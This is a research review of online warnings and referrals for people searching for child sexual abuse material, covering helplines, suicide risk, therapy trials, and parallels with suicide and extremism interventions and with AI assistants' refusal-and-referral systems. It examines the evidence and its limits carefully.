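They also recommend that companies introduce future warnings through randomised trials. Google could randomly show people in the same country either the old or the new version, so that news of an arrest would affect both groups equally. A third version with the new wording and the old links would separate the effects of those two changes, and everyone would still see a warning. To measure the effect of having a warning at all, Google could introduce one for a random half of users in a country that has none, while the other half continue to get filtered results without a warning.

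## Passing people on to a helpline or self-help programme

A warning can only refer people to help that someone else provides. If a user accepts, the result depends on how the referral works, whether anyone is available to respond, and whether the service can change the user's behaviour.

### Link, call, chat or transfer

Google's new warning linked to a local service in ten countries. Umbach and colleagues list a website in all ten, a phone number in nine and a live chat in five. None offered text messages.

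A website is available at any hour to any number of visitors, but they have to decide a second time whether to go on. A phone call connects the user to a person straight away, though someone in a shared home may not want to talk about this problem aloud. Live chat is quieter but still needs an available adviser. A chatbot could also transfer the conversation to an adviser so that the user doesn't have to start again.

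The helpline in the Pornhub trial was closed when people used the chatbot most. Scanlan and colleagues report that use of the chatbot peaked at 10 pm, and use of Pornhub itself between 11 pm and midnight. Stop It Now's helpline closed at 9 pm from Monday to Thursday and at 5 pm on Friday, and did not open at weekends. It was open for 56 hours a week, and its live chat for only 18. Someone who asked the chatbot for help at 10 pm on a Friday would have had to wait 59 hours to speak to an adviser.

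Scanlan and colleagues suggest letting users call from the chatbot or switch to the live chat without leaving it. They also propose using a new Australian helpline to cover British nights, since 10 pm in London is between 7 and 9 am in Sydney, depending on the time of year. Users in the trial asked for information about Stop It Now 1,656 times, or about three times a day, so a small evening team could probably have answered every request. If the chatbot had been more persuasive and one display in 100 had led to a call or chat, the helpline would have been harder to staff, because Stop It Now would have received about 1,600 contacts a month on top of its usual 920.

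A service can avoid the problem of opening hours by letting users send messages that an adviser answers later. The current version of ReDirection, the self-help programme linked from Ahmia, lets users write to a specialist in this way. An earlier experiment with the programme suggests that many users won't take up such an offer. In November 2022 its makers added an anonymous chat with a trained person, and after ten months they thought the chat had helped users stay motivated. But too few people used it for the makers to test whether it made the programme more effective, according to Protect Children's *ReDirection Survey Report* (2023).

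### Anonymity and language

People who fear arrest look for signs that a service could identify them. When Swedish researchers recruited people from dark web forums for an online therapy trial, they rebuilt the website so that it needed neither an email address nor JavaScript, a programming language that cautious users switch off because it can reveal information about them. *Features and functionality of the Iterapi platform for internet-based psychological treatments* describes how much work this took, since the chat and worksheets also had to function without JavaScript.

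In an emergency, an adviser can't send an ambulance to a caller who hasn't given a name or address. Anonymity may also conflict with the law. In some places professionals must report when they believe a child is at risk, and a service there has to tell users what it would pass on before they disclose it. This duty does not keep everyone away. Stephens, McPhail and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility Study of a Canadian Child Sexual Abuse Perpetration Prevention Program*, counted 162 people referred to Talking for Change, a therapy programme that works under mandatory reporting, and referrals rose each year. Nobody knows how many others stayed away because of the duty.

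A translated warning is of little use if it leads to a service in another language. The Swedish trial accepted people from anywhere in the world, but all its materials were in English. About four fifths of the participants whose region was known lived in Europe or North America. The revised programme is available in English, Swedish, Portuguese and German, according to the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf's *An internet-based intervention for individuals concerned about their sexual urges towards children*.

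### Five kinds of contact

Some people who call a helpline after a warning don't want to change. Scanlan and colleagues read the helpline's notes on the 68 contacts linked to the Pornhub trial and found five kinds of contact, though they did not count how many there were of each.

Some callers were panicking. They had usually seen one warning and thought they were now on a watch list or would go to jail. Several insisted that it had never happened before and promised never to look at pornography again. An adviser needs to check first that such a caller is safe, then explain what the warning means. To make this possible, the company has to tell the helpline in advance whether it records these searches or reports them to anyone.

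Other callers treated the helpline as technical support. They wanted staff to remove the warning so that they could carry on, and some became angry when staff couldn't. Explaining on the warning page that the helpline has no control over the website might prevent some of these calls.

The people the service was built for wanted guidance or counselling, and some came back several times. They need an adviser with clinical training and enough time, and another service to move on to. Staff also have to judge, without a validated tool, how likely these callers are to offend. Pellowski, Bergner-Köther and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a new tool for risk-assessment* that existing risk assessments are valid only for people with a conviction.

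A fourth group wanted information. Many were disgusted by the idea of searching for CSAM, denied ever having done so, and asked how to stay safe online. Some were probably telling the truth, since the list of banned terms includes many ordinary words. Advisers could drive these callers away by assuming guilt, but if they accept every denial, they could miss someone who is testing whether it is safe to say more.

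The last group wasted the advisers' time, and some callers masturbated during the call. Staff need clear permission to hang up, and support afterwards. To discourage such callers, a chatbot could ask a question or two before transferring anyone, but every extra question would also give a frightened person another chance to leave.

### The risk of suicide

Panicked callers need particular care because suicide is common among people who learn that the police are investigating them for CSAM offences. *Understanding Risk of Suicide among perpetrators who view child sexual abuse material* (Kothari, Key and colleagues, 2021) reports that Operation Notarise, a large British police operation, led to 750 arrests and 24 suicides, or about one suicide for every 31 arrests. The researchers interviewed 16 law enforcement officers, six Stop It Now helpline operators and five offenders. They identified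 arrest, bail, charge and sentencing as the most dangerous periods, and found that stigma and shame added to the risk.

Other studies have found similar results. Tuschick (2026), in *Suicide Prevention Measures for People Arrested or Under Investigation for Sexual Offences*, reviewed 44 sources for a British policing research partnership. In one study, about one in 24 men under investigation for offences against children killed themselves, compared with one in 1,644 of those investigated for offences against adults. In a study of FBI investigations into child sex crimes, more than a quarter of the suicides happened within 48 hours of the person learning of the investigation. Many of those who died had no history of mental illness, so a caller who seems to have been well until that day may still be in danger. Tuschick did not formally grade the quality of the studies, and some were small,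 but their findings on timing were consistent.

These rates don't apply directly to people who have only seen a warning, because someone under investigation may also have lost their devices, their job and perhaps contact with their children. No study has measured suicide after online warnings. But people who look for CSAM are vulnerable even before the police are involved. In a dark web survey cited by the Swedish trial's researchers, 49 per cent reported thoughts of self-harm or attempts at suicide. A panicked user may also wrongly believe that an investigation has begun. Companies have shown well over 100 million warnings, so even an added risk too small for any trial to detect could lead to deaths.

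This is a reason to be careful with threats, but not to avoid mentioning the law. "Viewing this material is a crime" states a fact, whereas "we have recorded your details" suggests that the police are coming. A service should use the second kind of sentence only if it is true, and should put an offer of help beside it. It also shouldn't promise that nothing will be reported unless it can keep that promise. A warning meant to encourage people to seek help would lose little by dropping vivid threats, since on Ahmia the texts about harm to children drew more clicks than those about arrest.

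The helpline is closed for 59 hours from Friday night to Monday morning, which is longer than the 48 hours in which many of the deaths in the FBI cases occurred. A warning page therefore also needs to show a crisis line that is open all night, and people should be able to see it without starting a conversation. Tuschick found some evidence that early contact with a service such as Stop It Now can reduce suicidal thoughts, but police referrals to these services were inconsistent and the services depended on charitable funding.

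### The dark web therapy trial

A helpline can be worth running because it keeps people alive, but the companies that link to these services also hope they will reduce offending. The best evidence that an online service can do so comes from *Effects of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy on use of child sexual abuse* (Lätth, Landgren and colleagues, 2022). The study tested Prevent It, an eight-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to recognise and change the thoughts and habits behind a behaviour. Participants worked through eight modules with homework, and a therapist sent them written feedback every week.

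The researchers advertised for participants mainly on dark web forums between 2019 and 2021. They enrolled 160 adults, nearly all men, who had viewed CSAM in the previous week, and randomly assigned half to Prevent It. The others received a psychological placebo, a course with the same therapists and format but without the techniques thought to change behaviour. Participants did not know which version they had.

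The main outcome was how many hours a week people reported viewing CSAM. Viewing fell in both groups, but faster with Prevent It. The difference in slope was −0.25 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.46 to −0.04), apparently in hours for each week of treatment, and the effect size was small (*d* = 0.18). If the changes followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Prevent It participant would have improved more than a randomly chosen placebo participant about 55 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

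Even this small difference may not be entirely due to the therapy. The Prevent It group started at an average of 6.7 hours a week and the placebo group at 4.8. If both groups had ended at the same level, the Prevent It group would still have fallen by 1.9 hours more, or about 0.24 hours for each of the eight weeks, which is almost exactly the reported effect. People who join a study during an unusually bad week also tend to improve without treatment. The researchers had planned a waiting-list group to measure this, but the organisation running the randomisation left it out by mistake.

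Dropout is a further problem:

| | Prevent It | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 80 | 80 |
| Completed no module | 23 | 4 |
| Completed all eight modules | 14 | 27 |
| Reported viewing time after treatment | 37 | 50 |
| Reported viewing time a month later | 16 | 24 |

The researchers had expected 80 per cent to finish. Their analysis used whatever each of 154 people had reported, and assumed that those who stopped answering were not doing systematically worse than their earlier answers suggested. But people who relapsed may well have been the most likely to stop answering. Among those who answered at the end or a month later, about half in each group reported no CSAM use in the previous week, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

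Prevent It asked people to analyse their behaviour from the start, whereas the placebo began gently with an introduction to the study. Lätth and colleagues suggest making Prevent It's first modules more like the placebo's. They also caution against offering people only support and reflection, because the placebo group reported more negative side effects.

### Other services and newer trials

*Web-Based Initiatives to Prevent Sexual Offense Perpetration* (Hillert, Haubrock and colleagues, 2024) found 18 studies from the previous ten years, six of them reports of randomised trials, and calls the results promising. However, only one of the six reports, on the Swedish trial, was about treating people who view CSAM. Four were about male students, and two of those covered the same trial. The last was on a trial of exercises lasting five to ten minutes for men who had sexually assaulted someone.

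The review includes Troubled Desire, a German self-help app available in seven languages, because its makers had described 4,161 users. About 79 per cent of them reported a sexual interest in children. The makers had published nothing on whether the app changes users' behaviour.

Most of the evidence on Stop It Now concerns help-seeking. Smith reports that a 2015 advertising campaign led to 25 per cent more calls and five times as many website visits. People who used the online self-help also said they had stopped using pornography or put filters on their devices. These accounts are encouraging, but they come from people who chose to give them, and there was no comparison group.

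ReDirection has similar feedback, and more trials are on the way. Three quarters of its users said that their use of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) had decreased or stopped, according to Protect Children's *ReDirection Self-Help Program for users of child sexual abuse material*. People who left after one page are unlikely to have answered. A randomised trial ran in 2023 and 2024, and its preliminary findings show that the programme reduces CSAM use, according to Protect Children's *ReDirection Program*. The results are still unpublished, and *Identity under threat* lists the papers as in preparation in 2026.

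Another trial compares an older version of ReDirection, the current version with messaging, and a six-week waiting list (*ReDirection / Self-Guided ICBT to Reduce the Risk of Child Sexual Abuse*, BiotechHunter's copy of the registry entry). The waiting list should show how much people improve without treatment, which the Swedish trial could not. But people on the list start the programme after six weeks, so the comparison can't show whether any benefit lasts.

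Lasting change is hard to achieve even with more intensive treatment. Germany's Prevention Project Dunkelfeld treats men who seek help for a sexual interest in children. *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse and the Use of Child Sexual Abuse Materials* reports that 46 of 56 men in the project used CSAM before treatment, 35 did afterwards, and 42, or three quarters, did at a later follow-up. Many had moved to less severe material, which is some improvement.

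### From 100,000 warnings to changed behaviour

No study has followed people from a warning to a change in offending, but the separate results can be joined into a rough estimate. The number of people who change because of a self-help programme is

*W · c · s · b*

where *W* is the number of warnings, *c* the share that lead to a visit, *s* the share of visits that lead someone to start a programme, and *b* the share of starters who stop or greatly reduce their viewing because of it. People who would have stopped anyway don't count.

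The table does this for three services. An asterisk marks every number that depends on an assumption.

| Per 100,000 warnings | Pornhub UK | Project Intercept partners | Ahmia's new page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to a help service | 89* | 975 | 15,670 |
| Calls and chats with an adviser | 2.5 | 27* | No helpline link |
| People who start a programme | 2.6* | 28* | 456* |
| People who finish it | 0.5* | 5* | 80* |
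| People who change because of it | 0.3* | 3* | 46* |

The visit figures come from the click counts for each service, except that the Pornhub figure is based on the assumption that a fifth of all visits from the warning page came through the chatbot. The figure of 27 calls and chats is based on the assumption that the ratio of contacts to visits was the same as on Pornhub, 2.8 per cent.

The next two rows use figures from the Swedish trial. It enrolled 160 people from 5,504 registered visits, which gives an assumed *s* of 2.9 per cent. This could be too low, because enrolment required an interview that usually lasted an hour or two, and ReDirection has no interview. It could also be too high, because the trial counted only visitors who had generated a study ID or left an email address. The assumed completion rate, 17.5 per cent, is the share of the Prevent It group who finished all eight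 modules.

The last row assumes that *b* is 10 per cent. No trial supports that figure, and the Swedish researchers found no clear effect on the share who stopped completely. At 30 per cent the middle column would rise from 3 people to 8, and at zero nobody would change. The estimate also leaves out anyone who changes after talking to an adviser, because nobody has measured how often that happens. If 10 per cent of the 27 contacts led to a change (also an assumption), that would add about three people.

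The largest difference between the columns is in clicks, but the Ahmia column is probably too optimistic. Some people probably clicked more than once, and someone who clicks out of curiosity is less likely to start a programme than a volunteer for a therapy trial.

Far more people may stop searching, at least briefly, without using a service. Google's new warning led to about 3,800 fewer sessions with a repeated search per 100,000 than the old one. To compare this with the benefits of therapy, we would need to know how long each effect lasts, and the Swedish researchers followed people for only a month after treatment.

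## Interventions for people searching about suicide or violent extremism

Google began showing a helpline number to people who searched about suicide in 2010, three years before it started warning people about CSAM. Suicide researchers have since run randomised trials to test whether an automated conversation can persuade reluctant people to contact a helpline. Nobody has published such a trial for CSAM. Violent extremism resembles CSAM more closely, because the person searching may be a danger to others, but researchers in that field have measured much less.

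### Crisis boxes and helpline adverts

A crisis box is a panel at the top of the search results that shows a suicide helpline number. It leaves the results in place, so a page describing a method of suicide can appear just below the number. Google and Pornhub, by contrast, filter or block results when they show CSAM warnings.

In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) studied what people searched for after seeing a helpline notice. They used ten months of Bing searches and a smaller set of Bing and Google searches from people who had agreed to share them through a browser toolbar. Yom-Tov worked for Microsoft, which owns Bing. The test statistics in the paper imply that about 1.5 per cent of users clicked on the notice. Of those who clicked, 38.6 per cent later made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1 per cent of those who didn't,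 a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People who click probably differ from people who don't, so it is better to compare Google and Bing users in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Google showed the notice and Bing did not. In Taiwan, 75.5 per cent of Google users searched about suicide again, compared with 80.1 per cent of Bing users. By a rough calculation from the published *p*-value, the true difference could be anywhere from 13 percentage points fewer repeat searchers with the notice to 4 points more. The Hong Kong percentages are consistent with groups of only 23 and 28 people. Cheng and Yom-Tov found no sign of harm and concluded that any benefit to search behaviour must be small, but samples of this size could have missed a useful one. They also had no record of people who read the number and dialled it.

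Researchers can count calls more easily when the intervention is an advert. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes a campaign that ran in the United States for 16 days in 2019. Twenty-eight suicide-related search terms triggered an advert, which led to a page containing little except a link to the national hotline. Google showed the advert 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times (4 per cent) and made 101 calls, at an average cost of $13.57 per call. That is one call for every 163 displays, whereas the Pornhub chatbot led to one identified contact for every 41,000 displays. Some of the people who saw the advert were already looking for help, which partly explains the gap.

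A second campaign, in Australia in 2022, used a wider list of searches, including ones about loneliness and debt. These "low-risk" searches accounted for nine tenths of the 120,881 displays. About 5 per cent of displays led to a click, and 23 per cent of clicks led to what the researchers counted as engagement, which could be calling a service or just staying on the site for two minutes. The researchers randomly sent visitors to a general page or to one tailored to their age group. Tailoring did not help, and among people who made low-risk searches it reduced engagement from 24 to 20 per cent.

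Adverts with high click rates do not always lead to many conversations. In Quebec, adverts aimed at people searching about anxiety and depression had click rates of 13.7 and 9.5 per cent, according to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*. Only 0.38 per cent of those clicks led to a crisis chat, compared with 1.93 per cent for the suicide campaign. For the American page, 15 per cent of clicks led to a call, perhaps because the page offered almost nothing else to do.

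The best wording seems to depend on the search. Onie, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement*, compared the Australian adverts with a later set that used the word "suicide" or "suicidal":

| Search | Click rate without the word | Click rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, without mention of suicide | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Explicitly suicidal | 3.5% | 4.9% |
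| Looking for help with suicidal thoughts | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The increase for explicitly suicidal searches was only borderline statistically significant. The two sets also ran five months apart, in March and August, so something other than the wording could have changed the rates. But a seasonal change would be unlikely to raise two of the rates and nearly halve the third.

### Help messages on social media

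Social networks show similar messages when someone searches for or posts about self-harm. Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,294 people in 2022 for *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*. Most respondents were young women or girls, and 95 per cent had harmed themselves. More than three quarters had seen a message pointing to help, and 34 per cent had contacted a professional service of the kind these messages list, though not necessarily because of a message. 21 per cent said such a message would stop them searching for self-harm content. Just over half thought the services weren't relevant to them, and one interviewee in Britain complained that the phone numbers were usually American.

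Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. About a fifth of respondents had had a post removed or censored because it showed healed scars, and almost 90 per cent of those described the experience as harmful. More than 90 per cent of respondents said they would probably click on an image even if it was blurred. *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* reports repetition, spelling mistakes and broken links in the support resources on Instagram and TikTok.

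Some studies have examined what happens after people reach a helpline. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reports an American study of 376 callers, in which 44 per cent of the suicidal or crisis callers whom the helpline had referred to mental health care went on to use it. Gould (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*, describes interviews with 155 users of a crisis line for veterans. Nearly 83 per cent of the suicidal callers said that the contact had helped stop them from killing themselves. However, the interviewers could speak only to survivors, and everyone interviewed had also been referred to a suicide prevention team.

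### The Koko trial

Seeing a phone number doesn't help someone who has already decided not to call. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (2019), Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock therefore tested whether a chatbot could change such people's minds by asking for their reasons and answering them. They used an app from Koko, a company Morris co-founded.

Koko's users post anonymously about stressful situations and help each other see them differently. Between 10 August and 20 September 2017, the app randomly assigned each of 39,450 new users to one of two versions. A classifier read every post for signs that the writer was in immediate danger, and three trained moderators reviewed the uncertain cases, usually within two minutes. The trial included the 1,580 people whose posts the system flagged, of whom 775 had the version with the new intervention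 and 805 had the version without it.

The conversation went as follows:

1. The chatbot asked what was troubling the user most. The user could answer that the system had made a mistake.
2. If the user mentioned suicide or self-injury, it asked about suicidal thoughts, plans and past attempts. As soon as an answer indicated high risk, it stopped asking.
3. It showed a list of crisis services suited to the user's country and problem. For the control group, the intervention ended here.
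4. It asked the treatment group how likely they were to try these services. Users who answered "very likely" went straight on.
5. The others saw a menu of five common reasons for not using a crisis service. Choosing one brought up two or three sentences in reply. Users who feared that a helpline would send the police, for example, read that this happens in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

Only 22 per cent said they were very likely to use the services. Among the rest, 53 per cent chose "I just want to chat" as a reason, 43 per cent didn't want the police called, and 31 per cent felt their thoughts were too intense. Fewer distrusted professionals or had no phone.

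Five hours after the screening, the app asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. 652 people (41 per cent) replied, and about half of them began replying within 11 hours of seeing the list. Among those who replied, 48.9 per cent of the treatment group and 39.8 per cent of the control group said yes (*p* = .02). If nobody who didn't reply had tried a service, the rates would be 20.5 and 16.1 per cent, or one extra person trying a service for every 23 who got the intervention.

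Jaroszewski and colleagues relied on users' own reports, and there are reasons to doubt some of them. The chatbot had pressed the treatment group harder, which may have made them more inclined to say they had followed its advice. Also, 41 per cent of the people who had told the chatbot they weren't in a crisis later reported using a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people had denied a real crisis, but their later reports could have been inaccurate instead.

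It is also unclear which part of the conversation worked. People who explored more reasons were no more likely to report using a service. The question "how likely are you?", which the control group never answered, may by itself have prompted some users to act.

The classifier's accuracy depends on how common crises are, as with CSAM triggers. In tests, about 90 per cent of the posts it flagged did involve a crisis, but so did around a fifth of all the test posts, it seems. Koko flagged only 5.4 per cent of the users who posted, which suggests that crises were less common in practice. If the error rates were the same, perhaps two thirds to three quarters of those flags would have been correct. When the chatbot asked flagged users whether they were in a crisis, 65.5 per cent said that they were.

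### Later trials

A Dutch trial modelled on Koko's used a more reliable measure and found no increase in contact with the helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited people who had taken a test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the national helpline, and randomly assigned 1,222 who had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of calling. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. One group then read a reply to that reason, with quotations from counsellors and a former help-seeker, while the other read the helpline's usual advice.

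At the end, everyone could press "exit" or "helpline". Among the 772 who finished, 33.1 per cent of the group with tailored replies pressed "helpline", compared with 35.7 per cent of the other group (odds ratio 0.87, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18). The tailored group did say they were more likely to contact the helpline later. This difference between what people said they would do and what they did is a reason to be cautious about Koko's self-reported results. However, the trials differed in that the Dutch control group had also had to think about their reasons, and everyone in the Dutch trial was already on a helpline's website.

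Fewer than 10 per cent of the site's usual visitors go on to the contact page after the test, and both Dutch groups pressed "helpline" far more often than that. Volunteers for a study may be more willing to accept help. A page with only two buttons may also have made contact easier. Clicks similarly rose when Ahmia simplified its warning.

Even well-designed trials have trouble recruiting participants. Harvard University's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)* tested the Koko approach on RallyPoint, a social network for American servicemembers and veterans, but the researchers stopped the trial early because too few people enrolled. The trial tracker Syfrah lists an enrolment of 29.

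A French trial should provide better evidence about suicidal thoughts themselves. Morgiève, Leloup and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation*, describe a team of nurses and psychologists who talk to people aged 18 to 25 through Facebook Messenger. An automated reply greets each person and leads them to the study's website, which randomly assigns them to talk with the team or receive a list of services. The main outcome is the intensity of suicidal thoughts three months later. By December 2025, after more than three years of recruitment, the researchers had enrolled 375 people. They expect to publish the first results in early 2027.

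### The Redirect Method

The best-known intervention for people searching for extremist material also uses adverts. In the Redirect Method, a team chooses search terms that suggest an interest in an extremist movement and buys adverts that appear beside the results. The European Commission's *The Redirect Method* (2023) describes it as open for anyone to adopt. The adverts lead to videos or other material that challenges the movement's claims, or in some versions to a support service. The search results stay in place, so users can still click on the propaganda instead of the adverts.

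Moonshot, a company that counters violent extremism, developed the approach with Google for searches related to the Islamic State group. It later ran an American version with the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, for searches about white supremacism and jihadism. The partners wanted to make people less likely to consume or accept propaganda, and to collect data on what Americans were searching for, according to the Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism*.

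RAND, an American research institute, evaluated an earlier American deployment in 2018. The Anti-Defamation League's account of its own project, VOX-Pol's *“Redirect Method” Yields Valuable Insights for Countering Online Extremism*, notes that RAND thought the method showed promise. RAND meant that the method could reach people who were searching for extremist material and get them to the videos. It did not establish whether anyone who watched changed their mind. A student writing an essay about the Islamic State could click on the advert, watch a whole video and count as a success. Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019) concludes from RAND's report that future evaluations should look for changes in beliefs or behaviour.

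*New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* describes two Facebook efforts that were tied more closely to what users did. One was an A/B test of counter-messages among users who had engaged with Islamist extremist content. The other was more like a CSAM warning. When someone searched for white supremacist or neo-Nazi terms, Facebook offered a link to a charity that helps people leave such movements. Randomised trials are still unusual in this field, as RAND's *Evaluating Programs That Counter Violent Extremism* notes.

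### Conversations with people drawn to extremism

One-to-one contact has even less evidence behind it. The One2One programme used online services to find young people at risk of radicalisation and engaged with them directly. The Jackson School of International Studies at the University of Washington reviewed One2One and three other programmes. It judged that One2One had reached the right people, but that none of the four could link its work to later results. Getting a reply from a stranger with extremist views is an achievement, but a long online argument could leave their views unchanged or even harden them.

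AI companies have had a new reason to want such a service since February 2026, when the Canadian government threatened to intervene after OpenAI revealed that it had not told the authorities when it banned the account of a person who later carried out a deadly school shooting. ThroughLine, a New Zealand company, already directs users of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google products to crisis support for self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders. It was discussing a chatbot for people at risk of violent extremism with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism formed after the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026).

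The plan is for the tool to engage the user, judge what kind of help they need and refer them to it. ThroughLine already has a network of more than 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Companies Gear To Tackle Extremism With An Intervention Tool*. But few helplines for suicide or domestic violence are likely to have staff trained to talk to a would-be attacker. The OECD's *New Zealand Develops AI Tool to Redirect Extremist Users to Deradicalization Support* (2026) describes the tool as still in testing. ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, sounded more tentative when he told the reporter Byron Kaye that it was "something that we'd like to move toward".

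The Christchurch Call Foundation has tested how existing AI assistants respond to simulated users who praise terrorist attacks or justify violence. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* reports that the two organisations worked together on the simulated conversations and that experts checked the scenarios. The resulting benchmark, Elevate, covers 11 chatbots (Jankowicz, 2026, *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*). Because the users are simulated, the benchmark can test what a chatbot writes but not whether a real person would accept a referral.

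| Outcome | Suicide and self-harm | Violent extremism |
|---|---|---|
| Notice or advert shown | Counted in several campaigns | Counted in Redirect campaigns |
| Search not repeated | No clear change with crisis boxes | Not established |
| Link clicked | 4–5% of advert displays in two campaigns | Measured for Redirect adverts |
| Service contacted | 101 calls from one campaign; Koko users' own reports | One2One engaged young people |
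| Further care used | 44% of referred callers in one study | Not established |
| Change in the person | Callers' own reports; French trial due in 2027 | Not established |
| Fewer deaths or attacks | Not established | Not established |

### What carries over to CSAM

The most useful idea to borrow from Koko is asking people why they won't contact a service. More than four in ten of its reluctant users were afraid of the police, although they had no crime to hide. People who search for CSAM have much more reason to be afraid. Koko could truthfully tell its users that a visit from the police was very unlikely, but a CSAM chatbot would have to explain what the website records, what the helpline must report and what the helpline never asks for. An honest answer would put some people off. A menu of reasons would work even in a scripted chatbot, since most Pornhub users pressed buttons instead of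 typing. The Dutch result suggests that the gain could be small or nil, so the makers should measure how many people contact the service rather than how many say they intend to.

Offering messages instead of phone calls also looks promising. In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, 80 per cent said they would be more likely to seek or accept help through a messaging service than a helpline, and many Koko users just wanted to chat. But only 4 per cent of respondents to the survey were men or boys, while most people known to search for CSAM are men. Services would also need more staff to answer more messages. Casey (2026) reports in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* that the Irish text service spunout has had a rise in young people referred by AI chatbots who arrive in greater distress and take longer to calm.

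In the Australian adverts, naming suicide seemed to attract people who had searched for it by name and put off people who hadn't. This gives some support to using a firmer message for unambiguous CSAM code words than for other searches. Adverts could also reach people earlier, such as when they search for help with compulsive pornography use, without accusing them of looking for CSAM.

Findings about repeated searches on suicide don't apply to searches for CSAM. Someone who searches about suicide again may be looking for a helpline, and someone who stops may have attempted suicide, as Cheng and Yom-Tov note. With CSAM, each search prevented is a small benefit in itself. Crisis boxes also contain no threat and block nothing, unlike CSAM warnings, so their lack of a clear effect on searching isn't evidence against those warnings.

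More basically, a suicide helpline serves the caller, and though it may occasionally override a caller's wishes, it does so to keep that caller alive. An adviser talking to someone who views CSAM also has to think about children, and may have to act against the caller to protect them. Services for violent extremists face the same conflict, as the Canadian case shows, so the two fields could share rules on when to contact the police and how to tell users about those rules in advance. The Redirect Method's videos are a less useful model because they answer political or religious claims, while a person looking for CSAM usually wants images and is not defending a claim. Ahmia's text about harm to children rebutted an excuse in a single sentence, which is about as much as such a person is likely to read.

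Suicide researchers can also follow people up more easily than researchers who study CSAM searches. The French team uses participants' names and places of birth to check for deaths, and few people who search for CSAM would give those details. But Koko got replies from 41 per cent of its users through anonymous accounts. A self-help programme such as ReDirection could ask its users for permission to send a similar question, as long as the notification didn't reveal the programme's name to anyone else who saw it.

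## Generative AI assistants that refuse a request and refer the user

Search engines and pornography sites show warnings in place of material that other people made. A general-purpose AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could produce harmful material itself, so it has to refuse the request as well as respond to the person who made it. Users type whatever they like and often send many messages, which gives the assistant far more information than a short search query would, and far more chances to write something harmful.

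### From the request to the referral

Several layers usually shape an assistant's response. Developers train the model to decline some requests and to handle others with care. They add a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Separate classifiers scan the conversation and can block a reply or display a banner. Staff may then read flagged conversations, and the company can suspend an account or report its owner.

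Referral to help is most developed for suicide. When Anthropic's classifier detects that someone using Claude may need support, a banner shows a crisis service, such as the 988 Lifeline in the United States or the Samaritans in Britain. OpenAI updated ChatGPT in October 2025 to send sensitive exchanges to safer models, show crisis hotlines more widely and suggest breaks, according to Digital Watch's *New ChatGPT model reduces unsafe replies by up to 80%*. ThroughLine, the referral company that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use, matches each flagged user with a nearby, available service run by humans, as Kaye explains. This could avoid the closed-helpline problem in the Pornhub trial, as long as a service in the user's country is open at night.

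OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, explains that the company combines warning signs from several conversations because people at risk of suicide or violence may not reveal it in any single message. The model can also refuse a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk.

Human review helps only if the company acts on it. The person who carried out the Canadian school shooting had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan it, and OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting local police, according to Digital Public Square, but the company did not contact them. Banning or cutting off a user in distress can also leave them with nobody to talk to. ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, warned Kaye that if an assistant ends such a conversation, "no one knows that happened".

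People who ask for CSAM may get a less suitable referral. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, reliably refused clearly adversarial requests about child sexual abuse and frequently pointed users to resources for reporting, education and survivor support. These could help a survivor or a worried parent, but someone who wants to stop looking for CSAM needs a service such as Stop It Now. Google's warning emphasised similar resources before its redesign. ThroughLine's crisis categories also don't cover people who want to stop looking for CSAM. But OpenAI is among the companies that have deployed Project Intercept's warnings.

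### What the companies' scores measure

Anthropic reports separate results for the model alone and for claude.ai, its website, where a system prompt guides the same model. The table gives some results for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | Measure | Model alone | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky single requests about suicide or self-harm | Harmless replies | 99.3% | 100% |
| Innocent single requests on the same subjects | Refusals | 0% | 0.45% |
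| Longer conversations about suicide or self-harm | Appropriate responses | 60% | 94% |
| Risky single requests about eating disorders | Harmless replies | 95.7% | 99.4% |

The gap between 60 and 94 per cent is large even allowing for margins of error of 14 and 7 points. A charity that built its own chatbot on this model without adding similar instructions would start from 60 per cent.

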